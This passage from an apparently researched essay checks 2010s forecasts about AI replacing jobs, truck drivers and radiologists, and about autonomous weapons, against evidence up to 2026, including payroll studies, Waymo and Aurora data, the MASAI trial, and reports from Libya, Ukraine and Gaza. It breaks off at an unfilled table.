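The estimates also depend on the cut-off for "high risk". Both counted jobs with a probability of automation above 70%. With the cut-off at 50%, Frey and Osborne's share would rise from 47% to 64%, and at 90% it would fall to 31%. The OECD put another 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cut-off would raise its share from 14% to 46%. The gap between the two estimates would then be 18 percentage points instead of 33, though Frey and Osborne's covers the United States and the OECD's covers many countries.

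The labels are a more serious problem. Coelli and Borland could not see how anyone who had read the official list of an accountant's tasks, which includes interviewing staff and advising managers, could label the job fully automatable. They also criticised the assumption that machines would have all the data they needed. Collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so the assumption excluded some of the hardest work from what the group judged.

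They also found that the results contradicted the assumption that dexterity protects a job from automation. The occupations that needed the most dexterity generally got higher probabilities of automation, a pattern the classifier had learned from labels that marked sewing-machine operators and sheet-metal workers as automatable. It gave roofers a 90% probability and mathematicians under 5%.

### Two forecasts with dates

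Of the experts who responded to Pew Research Center in 2014, 48% expected AI and robots to have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, and 52% did not.

The optimists mostly relied on history. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the designers of the internet, said that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that somebody would have to build and maintain the new machines. Several expected much of the new work to be in programming. Other optimists thought ten years was too short for mass job loss. The pessimists answered that earlier automation had mostly affected manual workers and that office workers would be next. One of them, the consultant Jerry Michalski, listed work he thought would stay safe, including gardening, babysitting, coaching and editing.

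In January 2016 the World Economic Forum published a more precise forecast in *Jobs and the Future of Work*, based on a survey of heads of human resources at large companies. The report forecast that trends in the labour market could eliminate 7.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 and create about 2 million, a net loss of 5.1 million. Two-thirds of the lost jobs would be in routine office work.

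Robots and AI were a small part of the job-loss forecast in the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs*, though news reports often presented it as a forecast about them. Only 7% of survey respondents put AI among the most important trends for their industry, while 44% chose flexible working. They expected AI to reduce employment but robots and self-driving vehicles to increase it, and they thought political instability was a bigger threat to jobs than either. IT-Online reported that the survey pointed to a net gain in jobs in five of the 15 countries and regions it covered. In the United States, employers expected to create 1.37 jobs for each one lost.

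### What happened to the high-risk jobs before 2020

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 ratings with employment growth in 701 US occupations over the next five years. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The link was clearer when they used the exact probabilities instead of the high-risk label. Employment in an occupation rated at 100% grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in one rated at 0%.

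Even so, the automation ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in job growth between occupations. Most of the link between the ratings and job growth also disappeared after controlling for whether the work was routine, a distinction economists had used since 2003. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other groups grew by 11% or 12%. The ratings therefore added little to what economists already knew. One of the biggest misses was personal care aides, a job the classifier had given a 74% chance of automation. The number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

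Five years is a short time to test a paper's forecast for the next decade or two. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021) covers a slightly longer period, 2012 to 2019, in 21 countries. Total employment grew in every country. Across these countries, it grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. People with little education were increasingly concentrated in high-risk jobs, but their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, largely because there were fewer of them each year.

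In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a similar check by Michael Handel. He looked at occupations that writers on automation had often said would disappear, and found little sign that they were losing jobs faster than before.

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. It found no significant rise in the average level of automation. Increases in a job's automation did not predict a fall in pay or employment. The best single predictor of how automated a job was was whether the speed of a machine set the pace of the work.

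Robin Hanson acknowledged a weakness of this evidence in *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias: the experts' standards may have drifted. Someone who called a job "highly automated" in 1999 might have required far more automation to use the same phrase in 2019, so the reports would hide a real increase. All four tests also stop before 2020, when few employers had AI that could write a usable paragraph. They are good evidence against a wave of automation in the 2010s, but they don't measure the effects of chatbots.

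### Young workers after 2022

The most detailed evidence on the chatbot years comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. They grouped occupations by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do. A highly exposed occupation can still grow, because exposure does not measure job losses.

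Researchers found no widespread job loss. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment rose by about 4%.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap is larger than the actual fall because it also counts the growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

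Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing more of them. Young people in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before. The type of AI use also mattered, according to data on what people asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude. There was no such pattern in occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

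Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and some of their own checks weaken the case. When they adjusted for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 points to 9. This is hard to interpret, because AI is good at the sort of knowledge that people learn in college. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic in 2020, and 13 points of their later 30-point relative decline only reversed that boom. The other 17 points took them below their pre-pandemic level.

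Government data show a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll records, but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, and could have been zero. The two sources give very similar results for finance, information and professional services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller companies outside the sample.

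Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute much of the decline to remote work. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can help with, so it's easy to mistake one effect for the other. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of juniors shrank considerably once they controlled for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat this analysis with the payroll records, exposure still predicted a decline. The question is unsettled, and both causes may contribute.

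Two other well-known studies found no effect, but they measured different things. In 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found that the mix of occupations in the US was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT's release. A measure of the whole labour market can easily miss trouble among beginners, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll sample.

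Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. This is strong evidence about people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about those still looking for their first.

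National statistics for 2025, the year Pew Research Center asked about, show no sign of mass unemployment either. The US unemployment rate was about 4.5% in November 2025, compared with 6.1% in the month Pew published its forecasts.

Companies often mention AI when they announce layoffs, which may give news readers a different impression, but few of the announced cuts are attributed to it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts these announcements. In 2025, US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million planned cuts, or less than 5%. Even that number is hard to trust. An employer with falling sales has a reason to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about new technology than weak demand. Another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out reduced hiring, which is where the payroll records show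 the change.

### The 2013 ranking and today's exposed jobs

To check the order in which Frey and Osborne expected jobs to disappear, the table compares their probabilities with exposure to today's AI for ten occupations that match examples in Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The occupations are illustrations, not a random sample.

| Occupation | Chance of automation given in 2013 | Exposure to current AI |
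|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 98% | High |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | High |
| Receptionists | 96% | High |
| Construction labourers | 88% | Low |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% | Low |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | High |
| Application software developers | 4.2% | High |
| Computer systems managers | 3.5% | High |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | Fairly low |
| Marriage and family therapists | 1.4% | Fairly low |

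The 2013 ranking did well on clerks and on therapists, whose work depends on dealing with people, but it did badly on software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues single out software development and customer support for falling youth employment. The 2013 paper rated application developers about as safe as lawyers and gave customer support only slightly better than even odds of automation. It did better on telemarketing, another job that involves talking. It ranked telemarketers as the most likely of 702 occupations to be automated, with a 99% chance, and chatbots can now largely handle their work.

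The paper predicted that computers would mainly replace people in low-wage jobs that need little education, but today's exposed occupations are more often well-paid office jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates. The president's economic advisers made the same mistake in 2016, when they expected automation to hit lower-wage work hardest.

This was a reasonable belief in 2013. Frey and Osborne noted that computers could not hold a convincing conversation even in plain text, and thought this was because nobody could write down all the common sense that people share. Developers of language models got around the problem by training them on enormous amounts of text instead of writing common sense down as rules. Nobody has found an equally effective shortcut for robots doing physical work, such as carrying plasterboard up a staircase.

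### Verdicts on timing and form

| Forecast | Horizon | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of US jobs automatable | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Cannot be scored | Right about clerks, wrong about software and much manual work |
| 48% of Pew Research Center's experts: more jobs displaced than created | 2025 | Not yet | Right that office work would be affected, wrong about mass displacement |
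| World Economic Forum: net loss of 5.1 million jobs | 2020 | Cannot be scored | Right that office work would do worst |

The 47% estimate has no firm date, and there is no agreed test for whether a whole occupation has become automatable. Some readers took it to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear within twenty years. That period ends in 2033, but there was little sign of such losses by 2026.

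The deadline in Pew's question has passed, so job loss that hasn't happened yet counts as a miss. The US had about 19 million more jobs at the end of 2025 than in August 2014. That doesn't prove that AI created more jobs than it displaced, since the economy might have added more without it. But a net loss large enough to cause the social breakdown that some respondents feared would be visible, and none of the studies has found one. Treated as a probability, the 48% has a Brier score of 0.48² ≈ 0.23, hardly better than the benchmark of 0.25.

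The pandemic made it impossible to test the World Economic Forum's forecast of a net loss of 5.1 million jobs. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated that the world had 114 million fewer jobs in 2020 than in 2019, and nobody can isolate a loss of 5.1 million within a drop that large. The forecast was also less alarming than it sounded, because the countries in the survey had about two-thirds of the world's workers and the predicted loss was well under 1% of their jobs.

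Two forecasts from the US reports of 2016 have held up better. The Stanford panel expected AI to replace tasks before whole occupations, as it has in the decade so far. The White House expected cashiers' jobs to disappear or change, and the number of US cashiers fell from about 3.5 million in 2015 to 3.3 million in 2023. Self-service tills and online shopping, which need little AI, probably account for most of that drop.

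Nearly all of these forecasters pictured people losing jobs they already had, but the best evidence so far is of harm to people who weren't hired. This harm is harder to see and to compensate. A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer doesn't appear in any count of layoffs, and usually gets nothing from American unemployment insurance, which generally requires a record of recent earnings.

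## Truck drivers and radiologists

In the mid-2010s, forecasters often named truck drivers and radiologists as the first workers AI would replace. The US has more of both today than in 2016. Driving was much harder to automate than most forecasters expected. Within a few years, software could read some medical scans as well as specialists, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

### The dates given for driverless vehicles

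In the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey, 78% of respondents expected driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on US roads by 2025. The Forum listed lost jobs for taxi and truck drivers among the likely harms, and better safety among the benefits. A year later, the machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that by 2027 machines could do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a person.

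In December 2016, the White House published the best-known estimate of the jobs at stake. Its economists thought that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million of about 3.7 million driving jobs. They put the share at risk at 80–100% for drivers of heavy trucks, 20–60% for drivers of light delivery vehicles and 30–40% for school bus drivers. The shares were lower where drivers do much besides driving, such as carrying parcels or looking after children. Heavy trucks alone accounted for 1.3 to 1.7 million of the jobs at risk. The economists did not count any new jobs or give a timeframe. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, nevertheless presented the estimate as a forecast that self-driving vehicles would replace 2 to 3 million drivers over the next 15 years.

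Companies promised more, and by earlier dates. In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021. Argo AI, the company Ford was funding to develop the technology, closed in 2022. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. Tesla did not make the trip that year.

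### Driverless taxis and trucks in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. It keeps its exact fleet size secret, but *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, with service in 15 metropolitan areas.

Americans own more than 250 million cars and light trucks, so 10% would be at least 25 million. Waymo has less than one five-thousandth of that. It wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which would still be less than a thousandth of what the Forum's respondents expected two years earlier. Most people wouldn't call a car driverless if its driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, but a generous scorer could include the millions of cars with driver assistance, such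 as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes on the motorway.

Trucks are further behind. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. TechSpot reported that in early 2026 it had 30 trucks, 10 of which ran driverless. Many of its trucks still carried a human observer because manufacturers such as Paccar required one. That July Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet with nobody behind the wheel and said it would have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year.

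Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. Paxton points out that many of the companies that tried to automate trucking had failed by the early 2020s, even though the job looks easy to automate because it consists mostly of following a known route down a highway. One difficulty is weight. A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs about 160 metres to stop, so its software has to recognise a stalled car or a lost tyre from much further away than a self-driving taxi's does.

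There were too few driverless trucks to have a measurable effect on employment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in May 2016 and more than 2 million in May 2024. Their median pay rose from about $41,000 to $57,000, an increase of roughly 6% after inflation.

### Deaths on the road

Automated driving killed people long before it threatened many jobs. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

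The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. They had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was in control, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the employee to brake. The employee was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

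Drivers using assistance systems had died earlier. Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove into the side of a truck in Florida. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot that had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to play a part. In these cases, as in Tempe, the software worked well enough that the person in the driver's seat stopped paying attention.

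Cars with no driver have a much better record so far. In June 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 220 million driverless miles in five areas. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, compared with human drivers in the same places. The comparison ignores fault, so it includes crashes that Waymo's cars could hardly have avoided. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

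Waymo produced these figures itself, but outsiders can check much of the evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. It took Waymo's crashes from reports to the federal regulator and compared them with police-reported crashes on the same types of road. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply to rural roads.

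The data also can't yet show how many deaths the cars prevent. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so only two or three would be expected if average drivers had covered the distance Waymo analysed. Chance could easily halve or double such a small number, so the analysis groups deaths with serious injuries, which are more common. There is hardly any evidence on trucks. Aurora reports no collisions that its system caused, but large trucks are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and Aurora's have driven less than half a million miles.

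### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he had been right about the direction, though not the timing, and now expected radiologists to work with AI.

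Within five years, there was some evidence that he was right about image analysis. In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their software had judged 500 mammograms, X-rays of the breast, more accurately than any of six radiologists. But the test used old images, and nobody's treatment depended on the results.

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For a randomly chosen half of the women, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for this group than for the other and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0), without a significant rise in false alarms.

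Finding more cancers is not always good, because some grow too slowly to do harm. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, many of which an earlier reading had missed. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the radiologists missed much by doing fewer readings. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI alone.

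By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of the AI medical devices on its list. Most of the radiology devices help with one part of the work, such as measuring a tumour, sharpening an image or moving an urgent scan up the queue.

The number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Scanner operators are scarce too. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size would normally have, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

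### Why the jobs remained

Rare cases mattered in both occupations, but far more in driving. A radiologist can leave routine scans to software and spend more time on the unusual ones, because a scan can wait. In a truck going 65 miles an hour, anything unfamiliar has to be handled immediately. Software that handles 99% of a journey therefore saves an employer almost nothing in wages, because someone still has to be in the cab for the other 1%. This explains why driving jobs survived years of impressive demonstrations. It also means they could disappear quickly once software can handle the remaining 1%, because employers would no longer need anyone in the cab.

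In radiology, software can fail without anyone noticing. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. The program learned to recognise which hospital an image came from and used this as a clue, because pneumonia was much more common at one of them. It often did worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. Later systems are much better, but a doctor who relies on one still has to be able to spot its mistakes, as *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues.

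Radiologists need time to check what a detection program flags. Suppose a program catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, it will flag about 5 of them and 99 of the others, and a radiologist has to look at all 104. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort the true findings from the false.

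Law and liability protect radiologists more directly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Even with perfect software, a hospital couldn't replace its radiologists without giving up much of its income. It is also unclear who would be liable if software working alone missed a tumour. Rules are less strict in some places. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

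Law has been a smaller obstacle for trucks. Most states allowed them to run driverless before any company was ready, although California did not until 2026. Some old rules were still written for trucks with drivers. Federal law, for example, requires the driver of a broken-down truck to set out warning triangles on the road. Aurora had to go to court, and only in October 2025 got permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

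Setting out the triangles is also one of **the other tasks in the job**. Truck drivers inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with warehouse staff. Employers can give most of this work to people at depots, so it probably won't protect long-haul drivers' jobs for long. Radiologists' other work is harder to separate from reading scans. They advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out procedures such as biopsies. A 2013 study of three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images.

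Because reading takes up 36% of a radiologist's time, even a large gain in reading speed might change little. If software cut reading time by 44%, the reduction in readings in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16% of the radiologist's time (0.36 × 0.44 ≈ 0.16). A 19% rise in the number of patients would use up that time (1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19). Even this estimate is optimistic for the US, because much of the Swedish saving came from dropping the second reader, and American mammograms usually have only one.

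The remaining explanation is that **demand grew as reading became cheaper**. If a scan costs less to read, doctors may order more of them, and hospitals may need as many radiologists as before. Demand for scans did grow, but there is little sign that AI caused the growth. The US population aged and more people got health insurance, which would have increased demand without AI. If Langlotz is right, AI hasn't even made many readings faster. This explanation doesn't yet apply to truck drivers, because driverless trucks carry too little freight to affect freight prices.

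### Verdicts on driving and radiology

| Forecast | Horizon | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: driverless cars equal 10% of US cars | 2025 | Not yet | Arrived as small taxi fleets; deaths came before job losses |
| Grace and colleagues: AI can outperform truck drivers | 2027 | Not yet, horizon still open | Not scored, since it concerns an ability |
| White House: 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs threatened or altered | "Years and decades" | Cannot be scored | No sign of large losses |
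| Ford: cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Not yet | Not scored, since it concerns a product |
| Hinton: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | On time for mammograms, unsettled for the whole range of scans | Right about the task, wrong about the job |

The Forum's forecast is one of the worst of the period. Treating the 78% as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.78² ≈ 0.61, and the outcome was far from the threshold. The researchers' date for truck driving may turn out to be close. Aurora's trucks already do part of the job, but only on selected routes in the southern US. The company still loses money, so it has not shown that its trucks are cheaper than drivers.

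Hinton's forecast was better than its reputation, but his advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Radiologists in the US train for at least five years after medical school, so those who started in 2017 qualified in about 2022. Hospitals take on roughly 1,000 trainees a year. If they had stopped in 2017, the country would have had about 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026, in addition to the thousands of jobs employers were already struggling to fill.

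## Autonomous weapons

Besides forecasting that autonomous weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades", the signatories of the July 2015 open letter made three claims without dates:

- If any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable".
- The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare or costly materials.
- They would be ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.

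The Future of Life Institute has since counted 34,378 signatures. According to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, the signatories include the physicist Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee behind the Stanford report.

The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Their example was a small, armed four-rotor drone that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. The ban they wanted was narrower than this definition, covering only "offensive" weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and they explained neither phrase.

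### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies sent the United Nations a second letter, reprinted in full in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They warned that autonomous weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They added that despots and terrorists might use the weapons against innocent people, and that hackers might take them over. They gave no dates but wrote, "We do not have long to act." Toby Walsh, who helped organise both letters, told the magazine that in the short term he worried more about "stupid AI than smart AI", meaning machines too crude to obey the laws of war.

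The short film *Slaughterbots* came out that November. Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, a company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face, flies at their forehead and sets off three grams of explosive. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians from one party and students who had shared a video online. Russell says at the end that the film shows the results of combining and miniaturising existing technology.

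Brundage and colleagues, whose forecasts covered the period to February 2023, also expected that one person would be able to launch an attack with many armed drones. In one of their scenarios, attackers hide a bomb in a cleaning robot and sneak the robot into a government ministry. The robot cleans alongside the ministry's own robots until it recognises the finance minister's face, then drives up to her and explodes.

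Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought the film overstated the danger. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), he argued that the film's plot depends on doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds, that nobody would find a defence, and that terrorists would get hold of thousands of the drones and coordinate an attack. He pointed out that even netting can stop a very small drone.

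Other critics accepted the danger but doubted that a ban would work. Ryan Gariepy, the first person to sign the 2017 letter, could not name a defining feature of fully autonomous weapons that an outside inspector could easily check. The roboticist Mary-Anne Williams, who had signed in 2015, worried that a ban would leave countries that obeyed it exposed to those that didn't. By contrast, a writer in Popular Science came to expect a ban. He had once dismissed the campaign because he thought no army would want weapons that might turn on its own soldiers, but he called that view embarrassing in his 2015 article *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*.

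### Older weapons that fit the definition

For decades, armies and navies had used several weapons that selected and attacked targets on their own. The Phalanx, a gun on warships, can watch for incoming missiles and fire at them without an order. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours over an area its operators have chosen and dives onto any air-defence radar that switches on. According to a 2021 article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, even a land mine is a killer robot on a loose definition.

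Such weapons had also killed people by mistake. In April 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down an American fighter jet and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery's commander had only ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was set to automatic and fired.

The signatories worried mainly about weapons that recognise people. A Harpy responds to radar, and a child walking down the street doesn't carry a radar, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge. But software that recognises soldiers by their appearance could mistake the child for one. In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told diplomats that armies still used autonomous weapons mostly against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision.

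### Libya

In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts published the first widely reported claim that an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops during a spring 2020 offensive near Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

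The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself, and its manufacturer advertises that it can recognise vehicles and people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the drone, unlike the Harpy, is designed for use against people. This makes it very similar to the quadcopter in the 2015 letter.

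The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it does not establish that anyone used it in its autonomous mode or that it killed anybody. The report uses "or" in describing which kind of drone hit the convoys, so it does not specify which one did. News articles quoted its line about "significant casualties", but that line seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence vehicles. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that artillery and rockets were also hitting the same forces, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

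Kallenborn thought the panel had strongly implied autonomous use. He also explained that this kind of question may never be answered, because a Kargu-2 flying itself looks exactly like one flown by a person. Investigators would need its software logs or an honest account from the people who launched it.

### Ukraine

Drones now account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). A pilot typically steers a small drone by watching video from its camera. Both armies jam the radio link, and a drone that loses it usually misses.

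The common remedy is "last-mile targeting". While the video still works, the pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier or a bunker, and software keeps the drone heading for it even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent describes this as fairly standard on small attack drones and reports that one company's modules cost about $70. Last-mile targeting came into wide use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Because a person picks the target, these drones fall outside the 2015 definition.

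Some systems leave more to the software. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a tank would have failed without AI (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). He can set a rough destination several kilometres away, and the drone homes in once it recognises a vehicle (The Gaze, *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*). Ukraine's defence ministry says operators fly its long-range drones to a chosen square on the map, where onboard computers take over both navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). If the software decides which object in the square to hit, the drone fits the 2015 definition.

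Most outside assessments are more cautious. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found in *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* that drones still needed an operator to identify targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. The Ukrainian news agency UNN wrote in *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Euromaidan Press reported in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators also still choose their targets.

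The one specific claim of fully autonomous killing comes from a report that surfaced in June 2026. According to the report, Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and the drones killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

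Many of the people describing these systems have a motive to misstate how autonomous they are. Manufacturers want to sell autonomy, while the Ukrainian government depends on foreign support and says that people must make every decision to strike. Nobody has published a count of strikes in which software chose the target. The available evidence suggests that pilots still choose most targets and that software often finishes the attack. That may change soon. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

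### Gaza

In Gaza, software helped choose targets and people carried out the attacks. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. They said it had rated Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. An officer had to approve each name. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

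At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be mistakes. The officers also said that the army had bombed suspects in their homes and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence, and said analysts examined each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their accounts. Israeli bombing killed tens of thousands of people in Gaza, but nobody has established how many died because of a software recommendation.

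### How the definition decides the verdict

An attack has at least three steps: finding possible targets, choosing one and hitting it. The table shows who does each.

| System | Finds targets | Chooses one | Guides the strike | Fits the 2015 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
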